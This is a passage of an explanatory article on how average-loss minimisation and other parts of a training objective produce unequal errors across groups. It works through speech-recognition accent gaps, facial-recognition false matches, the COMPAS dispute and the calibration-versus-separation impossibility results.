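# How training objectives produce bias and opacity in learned models

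## What a model is trained to minimise

In machine learning, a computer fits a rule to examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Usually, a developer chooses a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the average of that number over the examples as small as it can. The quantity that training minimises, or in some settings maximises, is called the training objective.

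Models built this way often make more errors for some groups of people than for others. They can rely on cues that happen to accompany the right answer, and people usually cannot read their internal rules. Bad data is a common explanation for the unequal errors. Some research examines another explanation, that minimising an average produces unequal errors by itself, even when the data are sampled, measured and labelled correctly.

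Speech recognition serves as the example throughout. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) opens with the observation that speech recognisers reach high overall accuracy and still make systematically more errors on minority accents. Suppose a developer wants a program that turns speech into text and has 1,000 recordings of spoken English, 950 from native speakers and 50 from non-native speakers.

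### From examples to a trained model

Each recording is an example, and its correct transcript is the label. The model is a mathematical function from recordings to transcripts, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that function. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper has 244 million parameters in its small version and about 1.5 billion in its large one.

A loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is on one example. For quantities, the usual choice is squared error, (y − ŷ)², where y is the true value and ŷ is the model's output. If a recording contains 10 words and the model estimates 7, the loss is (10 − 7)² = 9; if it estimates 9, the loss is only 1. For choices among alternatives, such as which word someone said, the usual choice is log-loss, also known as cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct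 answer. If a speaker says "ship" and the model assigns that word a probability of 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If the model assigns only 0.1 to another speaker's "ship", because it gave most of the probability to "sheep", the loss is about 2.30.

Users of a speech recogniser care about how many words it gets wrong, but developers tend to train it on something like log-loss instead. In *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) give the usual reason for not minimising mistakes directly, which is that a count of mistakes is not differentiable and so has no slope for the standard training method to follow. Developers then score the trained recogniser by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken.

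Training works on the mean of the losses. For the two recordings of "ship" that mean is (0.22 + 2.30)/2 = 1.26. For a training set of n examples it is

(1/n) × [loss(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + loss(yₙ, f(xₙ))],

where f is the model, x₁ the first recording and y₁ its transcript. Average-loss minimisation means choosing the model with the lowest value of this mean. The literature calls it empirical risk minimisation, or ERM.

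The standard method is gradient descent. The gradient is the list of slopes of the average loss, one for each parameter, where each slope is how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. The algorithm starts from some initial parameters and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss: new θ = old θ − η × gradient, where θ stands for the parameters and η is the step size, or learning rate. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter θ, which it outputs as its word count for every recording, and the training set holds two recordings, of 1 word and 3 words. The average squared error is ((θ − 1)² + (θ − 3)²)/2, with slope 2(θ − 2). From θ = 0, with η = 0.25, the first step goes to 0 − 0.25 × (−4) = 1, the next to 1.5 and the next to 1.75, approaching 2. The average loss falls from 5 to 2 to 1.25 and levels off at 1, and it cannot reach zero because no single number equals both 1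 and 3.

A model with a low training loss may still do badly on recordings it wasn't trained on, so developers hold back a separate set of examples, the test data, and measure the loss on it after training. This loss too is normally a single average. To find out how well the recogniser does for non-native speakers, developers have to pick out those speakers' recordings and compute the mean loss over them alone. This mean is called the group loss, where a group is any set of examples that share an attribute, such as the speaker's first language.

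Real speech recognisers show large gaps in error rate between accents. *Connecting the Dots*, by Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight collections of accented English. In each collection, it compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error. Averaged over recognisers, the gap in word error rate ranged from 9 percentage points (Irish against Southern British English) to 26 (Vietnamese-accented against mainstream US English). Only two of the eight collections showed a statistically significant decrease in the gap over the period.

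### Four things called "the objective"

Someone who blames a disparity on "the objective" could mean any of four things: the loss on one example, the averaging over examples, the class of models that training may choose from, or the optimiser's preference among models that fit equally well. Textbooks make similar distinctions for other purposes. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), for instance, separates the data, the model and the algorithm. The finer division is more useful for tracing a disparity to its source. Later sections will state which of the four is responsible in each case, because a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

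For each recording, a phone has to decide whether its owner has just spoken the wake word. Hardt and Recht (2021), in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, derive the best rule for any set of losses. When correct decisions have zero loss, the phone should respond if the probability of "yes" times the loss for a miss is at least the probability of "no" times the loss for a false alarm. With equal losses, the threshold is a probability of 0.5. If the loss for a false alarm is four times the loss for a miss, the threshold rises to 0.8. A recording with a probability of 0.6 now gets no response, although the data and the probability haven't changed. If non-native speakers' recordings fall between 0.5 and 0.8 more often than other people's, the new loss makes the phone stop responding to a larger share of their recordings.

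Averaging the losses is a separate decision from choosing log-loss. The mean gives every recording the same weight, so the 50 non-native recordings carry a twentieth of the total. The developer could instead minimise the highest group loss, or give the two groups equal weight. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, a philosophical paper on algorithmic bias, objects that researchers often assume mean accuracy is the goal without treating it as a choice. Stinson thinks mean accuracy makes sense for normally distributed data, but much less sense for data with several clusters or long tails.

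The class of models is the set of functions that the parameters can express. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) points out that if the true relation is y = x² and the model is a straight line, more data will not make it accurate. Tests of speech recognisers suggest that design matters for accents too. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine recognisers on the same recordings of six accent groups and, for each recogniser, divided the highest group word error rate by the lowest. The ratio was 1.82 for the most even recogniser, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, and 5.34 for the least even, Whisper's large-v3. Among three recognisers of roughly 2 billion parameters, the ratio rose from 1.82 to 2.00 to 3.30 as the design compressed the audio more before passing it to the part that produces text. I would treat this trend cautiously, because it rests on three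 models from three makers, whose training data also differ.

The optimiser's starting point can also affect which model training produces. Suppose every training example has two cues, x₁ and x₂, both always equal to 1, and the label is always 2. A model that outputs a·x₁ + b·x₂ has zero loss whenever a + b = 2, so infinitely many models fit the training data perfectly. The slope of the loss is the same with respect to a and b, so gradient descent changes both by the same amount at each step. From a start at a = 0, b = 0 it ends at a = 1, b = 1. From a = 1, b = 0 it ends at a = 1.5, b = 0.5. On a new example with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 1.5. Both runs used the same loss, averaging and class of models, so the difference comes only from the starting point.

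A preference of this kind among equally good fits is an inductive bias. Many authors use the term more broadly. Duarte and colleagues apply it to network designs that build in the structure of images or sequences, and *The Technology of Outrage* extends it to loss functions. The narrower use has the advantage of keeping the optimiser's contribution separate from the other three.

### The best possible predictor

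Some errors are unavoidable, and it helps to know how many. Hardt and Recht illustrate this by predicting the sex of abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. Among rules that use only the ring count, the one that makes the fewest mistakes in the population predicts whichever sex is more common at each count, which means male for up to 8 rings and female for 9 or more. Even this rule is often wrong.

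The Bayes-optimal predictor gives, for every possible input, the output with the lowest expected loss over the whole population. Under squared error, it outputs the average label for that input. Under log-loss, it outputs the true probability of each label. Its own loss is usually above zero because identical inputs can have different labels. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (2026) makes this point for squared error. For example, "there" and "their" sound alike. If 60% of isolated recordings with that sound mean "there", a recogniser minimises its average log-loss, at about 0.67, by assigning "there" a probability of 0.6. A recogniser that always writes "there" will be wrong in 40% of cases.

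Even a perfect predictor can have higher error for some groups than for others. For example, some non-native speakers pronounce "ship" and "sheep" the same way. A recording of the word alone then does not show which one the speaker meant, so any model will have higher error on their speech.

Hardt and Recht's proof treats each input separately. When the class of models has no limits, the best output for one recording does not constrain the best output for another, so a sound that only non-native speakers produce would get its own best transcript, however rare it was. Conflicts between groups arise because real models are limited and data are finite, so the averaging and the class of models should be examined together.

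### Three senses of "bias"

Arguments about this subject often switch between different meanings of "bias". *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) presents a taxonomy of these meanings, three of which matter here.

In statistics, the bias of an estimate is the difference between its average over many samples and the true value. If a population speaks at 150 words a minute and a method's estimates average 140, the method has a bias of −10 words a minute. This carries no moral judgement, and inductive bias, the sense used above, has nothing to do with prejudice either. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) credits the computer scientist Tom Mitchell with an early argument, made in 1980, that learning systems need inductive bias because data alone are consistent with many generalisations and something has to select one. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023)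 defines social bias, the everyday sense of the word, as disproportionate weight for or against a person or group, usually in a way that people consider unfair.

The three kinds of bias are distinct but can affect one another. According to *How to Shift Bias*, an inductive bias towards the wrong answer adds to statistical bias, while a strong and correct one minimises it. The link to social bias is looser. Hellström and colleagues conclude that bias in the steps that lead to a model may or may not influence the finished model's social bias, and that the influence is sometimes good. A more neutral term for the measurable part of social bias is group disparity, which means a difference between groups in a model's errors or decisions and should always be reported with the measure used. Measuring a disparity, for example in word error rate, does not establish whether it is unfair.

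### The weak claim and the strong claim

In June 2020 a tool for sharpening blurry photographs turned a picture of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" and that the same system, with training data from Senegal, would make everyone look African. Stinson, who recounts the exchange, argues that this leaves out a second source of bias, the algorithm itself. One example comes from Ghadiri and colleagues, who studied k-means, a method that sorts points into k clusters by minimising their total distance from the cluster centres. They used it to find two clusters in data with a large, spread-out group and a small group some way off. Both centres ended up inside the large group. After a simple change to the objective, each group got its own centre.

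One might draw a weak or a strong claim from a case like this. The weak claim is that the objective contributes to disparities and to opacity, meaning people's inability to explain a model's outputs even with full access to the model. If so, changing one of the four parts while keeping the data fixed should change the disparity or the learned rule. The strong claim is that the objective produces disparities and opacity from faultless data.

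Whether a training set is "faultless" depends on how the word is defined. If one user in twenty is a non-native speaker, then 50 non-native recordings out of 1,000 is an accurate sample, with no faults in sampling, measurement or labelling. Many people would still call that training set biased. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, and both sides might recommend collecting more non-native speech, one to repair the data and the other to offset the averaging.

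For disparities, the k-means example shows that the strong claim can be true, because its points are artificial and so cannot have been sampled wrongly. Hashimoto and colleagues find something similar for prediction. In their analysis, a model can fail to control a minority's loss even when it minimises the expected loss over the entire population, with no sampling error. These results cannot establish how large the effect is in a recogniser that people use.

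Tests of finished recognisers do not give it either, partly because a group's share of the data does not reliably predict its error. *Synthetic Cross-accent Data Augmentation for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2023) describes a Dutch recogniser that made fewer errors for women than for men, although women were mildly under-represented in its training data (1,185 women and 1,678 men). It did significantly worse on non-native speakers. In *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026) compared error with the distance between a speaker's first language and English. Error generally rose with distance, but distance accounted for between 1% and 56% of the variation, and in one collection, recorded entirely in the United States, error fell as distance rose. Averaging could produce patterns like these, but so could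 the class of models, a skewed sample, or speech that is harder to transcribe. To separate these causes, an experimenter has to hold the data fixed and change the objective, or start from data known to be free of error.

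## How averaging the loss favours larger groups

An invented population contains no sampling or labelling errors, so it can show what averaging does by itself. It helps to rewrite the average loss first. In the training set of 950 native and 50 non-native recordings, the total loss is the native speakers' total plus the non-native speakers' total. Dividing by 1,000 gives

average loss = 0.95 × (native group loss) + 0.05 × (non-native group loss).

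With K groups, the average is α₁R₁ + … + α_K R_K, where R_k is the loss of group k and α_k is its share of the examples. These weights come from counting every recording once, so the developer need not decide whose errors matter more. If a change to the model lowers the native group's loss by 0.1, this contributes a drop of 0.095 to the average, so the average still falls even if the non-native group's loss rises by 1.8.

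### One answer for two groups

Suppose 90% of users need the answer +1, 10% need −1, and the model is a single number θ that everyone receives. Under squared error, the average loss is 0.9(θ − 1)² + 0.1(θ + 1)². Its slope is 2θ − 1.6, which is zero at θ = 0.8. There, the majority's loss is 0.04, the minority's is 3.24, and the average is 0.36. At θ = 0 both groups would have a loss of 1, but the average would be higher than 0.36, so gradient descent moves θ away from 0 and towards 0.8.

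Absolute error, |θ − y|, gives a more extreme outcome. The average loss falls steadily as θ rises from −1 to +1, so the minimum is at θ = +1, where the majority's loss is 0 and the minority's is 2. A majority of 51% would produce the same result. Squared error gives a less extreme result because a user's influence on θ grows with the size of the error. At θ = 0.8, each minority user has nine times the influence of each majority user, which balances the majority's being nine times larger. Under absolute error every user has the same influence, so the larger group alone determines θ. The disparity therefore depends on the loss for one example as well as on the averaging.

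Hashimoto and colleagues use the term "representation disparity" for cases where a model has a low average loss but a high loss for some group because that group is small.

### What the example assumes

The example assumes that one group is larger, that both groups share the model's parameters, and that the parameters that suit one group do not suit the other. Any of these assumptions may be false for a real system.

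If the groups were equal in size, the minimum would move to θ = 0 and both would have a loss of 1. In general, equal shares do not guarantee equal losses, because one group's answers may be harder to predict. This kind of disparity requires both unequal shares in the data and an objective that sums the losses. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey, calls the composition of the training data the primary cause of speech recognisers' unequal errors. Composition matters partly because the objective counts every recording once, so the averaging also contributes.

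The conflict between groups also has to be large. If the minority needed +0.8 instead of −1, training would give θ = 0.98 and the minority's loss would be about 0.03. In speech recognition, the conflict may be limited to particular sounds. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of speakers who pronounce "pen" like "pin". A rule that always transcribes that pronunciation as "pin" works for people who pronounce the two words differently, but it makes an error whenever one of these speakers says "pen".

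The easiest premise to challenge is that the groups share parameters. Let g be 0 for majority users and 1 for minority users. A model that outputs 1 − 2g gives everyone the right answer. Each group's term in the weighted sum now has its own parameters, so each reaches its own minimum whatever its weight, and the trade-off disappears. A speech recogniser might learn to separate the groups without anyone labelling the speakers, because accents are audible.

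A model that takes the group as an input can still fail the minority if it cannot vary the effect of other inputs by group. Suppose each user supplies an input x, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the right answer is x for the majority and −x for the minority. A model of the form a·x + b·g + c includes the group g, but its average loss is lowest when a = 0.8 and b and c are zero, which gives group losses of 0.04 and 3.24 again. The model needs another term, x·g, to reverse its answer for the minority.

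A cue that identifies users' groups imperfectly can reduce the minority's loss but not eliminate it. Suppose that in the single-number example, a cue identifies each user's group correctly 90% of the time. Half of the users it marks as minority actually belong to the majority, because the majority is nine times larger. The best answer is therefore 0 for the marked users and about 0.98 for everyone else. The minority's loss falls from 3.24 to 1.29, while the majority's rises from 0.04 to 0.10.

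*When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) measured how far the internal directions that encode who is speaking overlap with those that encode what was said in ten speech model configurations. Configurations with more overlap had larger differences between groups in the average output of a simple readout, with a correlation of 0.93. This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because the paper's own theorem implies that these differences grow with the overlap, and because they need not match differences in error.

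### Few examples

A model that treats the groups separately learns about the smaller one from fewer examples. Suppose it estimates each group's best answer by averaging noisy labels with a variance of 1. The expected extra loss from estimation is 1/n for a group with n recordings, which is 0.02 for 50 recordings and about 0.001 for 950. The smaller group's extra loss is nineteen times larger, even though the model doesn't have to compromise between the groups.

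Sharing parameters can then help the minority. If the groups' best answers differ by 0.1, one estimate from all 1,000 recordings gives the minority an expected extra loss of about 0.01, half of what it would have with its own estimate. If they differ by 0.5, the minority's expected extra loss from the shared estimate rises to about 0.23. The two estimates serve the minority equally well when the difference is about 0.15. So whether a small group gains from sharing depends on how similar it is to the large one and how much data it has.

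More data reduces only one of these two problems. Ten times as many recordings, in the same proportions, would cut the minority's 0.02 to 0.002, but the loss of 3.24 in the single-number example would stay the same, because that example had no estimation error.

### When badly served users leave

The shares themselves may change over time. Hashimoto and colleagues model a service that retrains on its own users. In each round, a fraction ν(R) of a group's users stay, where R is the group loss and ν falls as R rises, and b new users join:

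users next round = users now × ν(R) + b.

In each round, the developer minimises the average loss over the current users, and the new model determines who stays for the next round. For example, suppose each group gains 1,000 new users per round and loses a share of its existing users equal to its error rate. A group with a constant error rate of 10% settles at 10,000 users, and one with an error rate of 50% settles at 2,000.

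Their simulation uses this retention rule and starts with 1,000 users in each of two groups. The model has to divide the points into two classes with a straight line. One line works well for both groups, but the best line for either group alone classifies only half of the other group's points correctly. Training begins with the line that works for both. Random variation then leaves one group slightly smaller, the next line fits that group slightly less well, and more of its users leave. The group never disappears, because 1,000 new users join it every round, but the other group grows, and after 500 rounds almost none of the data comes from the smaller group. In most repeated runs, the model's accuracy on the minority falls rapidly after about 300 rounds.

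They also derive a condition under which a fair starting point is unstable, meaning that small departures from it grow. For k groups of equal size with equal losses, it is unstable if

M > k × (1 − ν)/(−ν′),

where ν′ is the slope of the retention function. M measures how strongly a small change in the groups' shares alters their losses once the developer retrains the model. The right-hand side measures how well the user numbers can absorb such a change.

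If two equally sized groups need θ = +1 and θ = −1 under squared error, training gives θ = 0 and both losses are 1. At θ = 0, the slopes of the two losses are −2 and +2, and the second derivative of the average loss is 2. M is the sum of the squared slopes divided by this second derivative, so M = (4 + 4)/2 = 4. If ν(R) = e^(−R), then at R = 1 ν is 0.368 and its slope is −0.368, so the right-hand side of the stability condition is 2 × 0.632/0.368, or about 3.4. M is larger than this, so the even split is unstable.

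Suppose one group starts a round 1% above its balanced size and the other 1% below. Training moves θ to 0.01, which lowers the larger group's loss to 0.98 and raises its retention rate by 2%. The larger group therefore keeps about 3% more users than it would at balance. At balance, retained users make up 0.368 of each group. After equal numbers of newcomers join both groups, the larger one is therefore about 1.1% above its balanced size, so the imbalance has grown by about a tenth.

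The spiral can be avoided. With ν(R) = e^(−2R), the right-hand side is about 6.4 and the even split is stable, because so many people leave each round that the newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers from each group, keep restoring the balance. Under absolute error no retention function helps, because the model fits even the slimmest majority exactly.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* describes the same loop for speech recognisers but gives no measurements of it. The loop also requires developers to retrain on data from current users. OpenAI trained the first Whisper models on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio collected beforehand, so users who gave up on them did not reduce that data. The loop seems more relevant to keyboards and voice assistants that learn from their users.

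### Utilitarian and Rawlsian readings

Minimising an average resembles utilitarianism, which judges a policy by its total effect on people's welfare. If squared error measures harm, θ = 0.8 does the least total harm. The economist John Harsanyi defended this approach by arguing that someone with an equal chance of being anyone in society should want the best average. Here, that person has a 90% chance of needing +1 and would choose 0.8.

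The philosopher John Rawls held that inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. Applying this difference principle to losses gives θ = 0. Hashimoto and colleagues interpret the principle this way, treating accuracy as the resource to distribute. They also borrow Rawls's claim that such an arrangement is stable because minorities consent to it, which fits their concern about users leaving.

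Rawls's main complaint about utilitarianism applies to the example. Nine people's small gains do not compensate a tenth person for a large loss, because the gains go to other people. A utilitarian might also object that average loss doesn't measure welfare. It averages over recordings rather than people, so someone who contributes 100 recordings has 100 times the weight of someone who contributes one.

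Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge three published objections to the Rawlsian reading but don't try to answer them. One is that the difference principle is extremely risk-averse. It ignores group size, so it would choose θ = 0 even if only one user in a million needed −1, raising nearly everyone's loss from almost nothing to 1. Another is that the principle protects an abstract worst-off group instead of actual demographic groups or individuals. For example, the people with the highest loss from a speech recogniser might be well-paid executives on business trips.

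The remaining objection comes from Harsanyi, who argued that utilitarianism with diminishing returns already gives extra weight to people who are badly off. The example supports this. If harm grows with the fourth power of the error, average harm is lowest at θ = 0.35, which is much closer than 0.8 to the Rawlsian answer of 0. Higher powers bring it closer still. Part of the dispute is therefore about how quickly harm to users grows as errors get larger, which developers could investigate.

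The effect of protecting the minority on overall accuracy also depends on the minority's size. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, reproduce a synthetic example in which average-loss minimisation classifies 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly. Distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises a worst-case loss instead, classifies 83% of the majority and 82% of the minority correctly. Kirat and colleagues describe the overall error as still reasonably low. If the minority were 10% of the population, switching to the robust method would lower overall accuracy from 93.1% to 82.9%. Switching would raise overall accuracy only if the minority were more than about 37% of the population.

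### Accuracy gaps in current systems

Recent tests still find gaps between groups in speech and face recognition. Shamsaie and Modarressi tested two closed-source models by changing only the speaker's voice and comparing the responses, and they report the same pattern as in the models whose internals they could inspect. Every voice read the same sentences, so differences in wording can't explain the pattern. But one Google system synthesized all the voices, so flaws in how it renders accents could explain some of the result.

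Ginjala and colleagues tested nine speech recognisers on real speakers from the United States, who all read the same prompts. Black speakers had the highest word error rate in all nine. In Qwen3-ASR-1.7B the rates were 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for White speakers. In Whisper's large-v3 they were 10.3% and 9.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In 2022, Scott and colleagues tested commercial products from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM with only 16 people. The mean error rates across these products were 20% for African American, 15% for Caucasian American, 21% for Yakama and 23% for ChicanX speakers. Because the study was small and dates from 2022, its figures are weak evidence about the products now on sale.

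If limited capacity were the main problem, larger models should have smaller gaps, but the evidence is mixed. The ratio between the highest and lowest error rates across ethnic groups fell from 4.04 in the small Whisper model to 3.13 in the large one, while the ratio across accents rose from 3.23 to 5.34. Much of the rise came from Indian-accented speech, where half of the large model's errors were inserted words, often in repetitive loops. This looks more like a malfunction than a trade-off in accuracy between groups.

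Training data seem to affect error rates a good deal. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) tested five speech recognisers on conversational African American English. The smallest, Whisper tiny.en, had the lowest word error rate, 28.5%, against 42% to 56% for the others. The paper notes that this is consistent with the model's much larger and more diverse training data. All five made more errors when speakers left out forms of "to be", as in "she nice". These figures cover only one dialect, so they don't measure the gap between it and other dialects.

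Face recognition has produced some of the widest gaps. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory searched for people who were not in its test database and counted how often the software returned a match above a similarity threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, this happened in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The 5.5% figure averages very different rates for Black women (9.9%) and Black men (0.4%).

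At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software missed more people who were in the database. It found 98% of Asian, 91% of White and 87% of Black subjects. Asian people make up 9.3% of the population of England and Wales and White people 81.7%, so population share does not predict whom the software finds most reliably. The relevant shares are those in Cognitec's training data, which the evaluation did not examine.

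People choose the threshold after training. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that forces had pressed to keep a system they knew was biased, because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reported that the police inspectorate found in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

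Gaps this large are avoidable, at least on good photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that Idemia's software made no errors for any group on the same test images across a wide range of thresholds. Outside that range, differences between groups reappeared. The photographs therefore contained enough information to identify everyone correctly, and Cognitec's errors came from its software and the threshold. Idemia may have had more varied training data, a different objective or a better model.

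## Which fairness criteria loss minimisation meets and breaks

Idemia's software could avoid errors for every group because a good photograph shows whose face it is. Errors are rarely avoidable when predicting people's futures. A loan application does not show for certain whether the applicant will repay, so even the best possible predictor makes errors, and its error rates can differ between groups.

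### Four criteria and an example

Let Y be 1 if a person has the outcome, such as defaulting on a loan, and 0 otherwise. S is the model's score, between 0 and 1, and G is the person's group. E[Y | S, G] is the average of Y among people with a given score in a given group.

| Criterion | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | E[Y \| S, G] = S | In each group, 20% of the people with a score of 0.2 default. |
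| Sufficiency | E[Y \| S, G] = E[Y \| S] | People with the same score default at the same rate, whatever their group. |
| Separation | E[S \| Y, G] = E[S \| Y] | Defaulters have the same average score in every group, and so do repayers. |
| Independence | E[S \| G] = E[S] | Every group has the same average score, whatever its default rate. |

Calibration implies sufficiency. Stricter versions of separation and independence require the whole distribution of scores to match across groups, not just the average. For yes-or-no decisions, separation means that groups have the same false positive rate (the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags) and the same false negative rate (the share of people with the outcome whom it misses).

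Suppose a bank scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and refuses anyone with a score above 0.5. The scores are calibrated in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.2 | 500 people, 100 default | 800 people, 160 default |
| Score of 0.8 | 500 people, 400 default | 200 people, 160 default |
| Base rate (share who default) | 50% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/680 = 5.9% |
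| False negative rate | 100/500 = 20% | 160/320 = 50% |

The bank makes 200 mistakes in each group, and 80% of the people it refuses in each group would have defaulted. But an applicant who would have repaid is more than three times as likely to be refused in group A as in group B. The data contain no errors, and the bank applies the same cut-off to everyone.

### Why low loss brings calibration

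*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) shows that minimising average loss tends to produce calibrated scores even when training does not explicitly require calibration. Suppose the people in one group with a score of 0.2 default 30% of the time. Raising their score to 0.3 would lower their average squared error by (0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.01. Miscalibration therefore adds avoidable loss, so a model with little avoidable loss cannot be badly miscalibrated.

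Their theorem makes this precise:

calibration gap ≤ 4 × √((L − L\*)/κ).

The calibration gap is the average distance between a person's score and the actual rate of the outcome among people with the same score and group. L is the model's expected loss, and L\* is the loss of the best possible score that uses both the features and the group. The constant κ depends on the loss function and is 1 for squared error. The same bound holds for the sufficiency gap, so if the excess loss, L − L\*, is 0.0001, neither gap can exceed 0.04.

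The guarantee is weaker for small groups. For a single group that makes up a share p of the population, the bound is 2 × √((L − L\*)/(pκ)), or 0.09 for a group with a 5% share and the same excess loss. A model's average loss can therefore be close to the best while its scores for a minority are still misleading.

The theorem covers squared error, log-loss and similar losses. Its hardest condition to meet is that the excess loss be small, because L\* is the loss of a score that uses everyone's group. Under squared error, the excess comes from too few examples, too limited a class of models, and features that do not reveal the group when the group matters to the prediction. More data cannot remove the third source. If two equally large groups have identical features but default at rates of 40% and 60%, a model without access to the group predicts 0.5 for everyone. Its excess loss is 0.01 and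 its scores are wrong by 0.1 in each group, however many examples it is trained on.

A similar problem affects COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to judge how likely defendants are to reoffend. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) criticise several formal definitions of fairness, including the rule that a model should ignore characteristics such as gender. COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, ignored gender. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that about 55% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with about 65% of men with that score. A judge who assumed that the same score meant the same risk for both would hold women to a stricter standard.

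### Why low loss breaks separation and independence

For separation, Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound:

separation gap ≥ C × Q − 2 × √((L − L\*)/κ).

Q is the average distance between a group's base rate and the overall base rate. C is the share of the outcome's variance that the features and the group leave unexplained. In the loan example, the base rates are 0.50 and 0.32 and the overall rate is 0.41, so Q is 0.09. Each applicant's outcome has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, compared with 0.24 for the whole population, so C is about 0.66. The bound for a model with no excess loss is therefore 0.06, which equals the separation gap of the bank's scores. The bound for independence is the same without the factor C, or 0.09 here.

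As training reduces the excess loss, the subtracted term shrinks and both lower bounds rise. A model close to the optimum must therefore have gaps, but not every improvement widens them, since a bad model may have large gaps too. If the bank gave everyone a score of 0.41, the scores would satisfy separation and independence, but their average squared error would rise from 0.16 to 0.24, and they would understate the risk in group A and overstate it in group B.

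Nobody knows L\* for real data, so Liu and colleagues could not test the bounds directly. Instead, they varied the number of training examples and features, since both should affect the excess loss. Their main test was to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, using the Adult data set, which has 14 features for each of 48,842 people. They used 80% of the data to train a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability.

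The scores were approximately calibrated by gender and race, and only slightly less so when the model did not receive the group as an input. They were also close to calibrated for groups defined by age, education or combinations of race and gender. With more training examples, the sufficiency gap for race approached zero but the separation gap did not fall. Removing features raised both the loss and the sufficiency gap.

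The Broward County data, with seven features of 7,214 people, gave a similar but noisier result. The sufficiency gap for race fell with more examples, while the separation gap levelled off at 0.05. For gender, the sufficiency gap stayed at about 0.03. These tests support the theorem for a simple model on tabular data, but less strongly for small groups, because wide confidence intervals can hide real miscalibration.

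### The COMPAS dispute

Those data come from an investigation by ProPublica, a US news organisation. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire that does not ask about race. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared these scores with new arrests over two years, counting 5 or more as higher risk. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants had a higher-risk score. Among those with a new arrest, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants had a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

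Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS and has since been renamed equivant, rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a higher-risk score meant much the same for both groups, because 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants with such a score were arrested again. Northpointe called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores.

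ProPublica replied that this was true but incomplete, because it took the point of view of judges, who see the score and want to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend. Defendants who will not reoffend want to know how likely they are to be wrongly flagged, and that chance was almost twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from a defendant's.

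*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling ProPublica's data had raised the measured two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the share of flagged people who reoffend but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the central disagreement remains.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains the disagreement with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

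FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value (PPV, the share of flagged people who have the outcome), their false positive rates and false negative rates cannot both be equal. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants had a new arrest. If COMPAS had given White defendants the same PPV and false negative rate as Black defendants, the White false positive rate would have been about 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants.

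### The impossibility result

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a related result for the scores themselves. Suppose a score is calibrated within each of two groups, and the average score is the same in both groups among people with the outcome and also among people without it. Then either the features determine every person's outcome with certainty, or the two groups have equal base rates.

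The reason is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If x is the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it, then (1 − p)x + py = p, which gives

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

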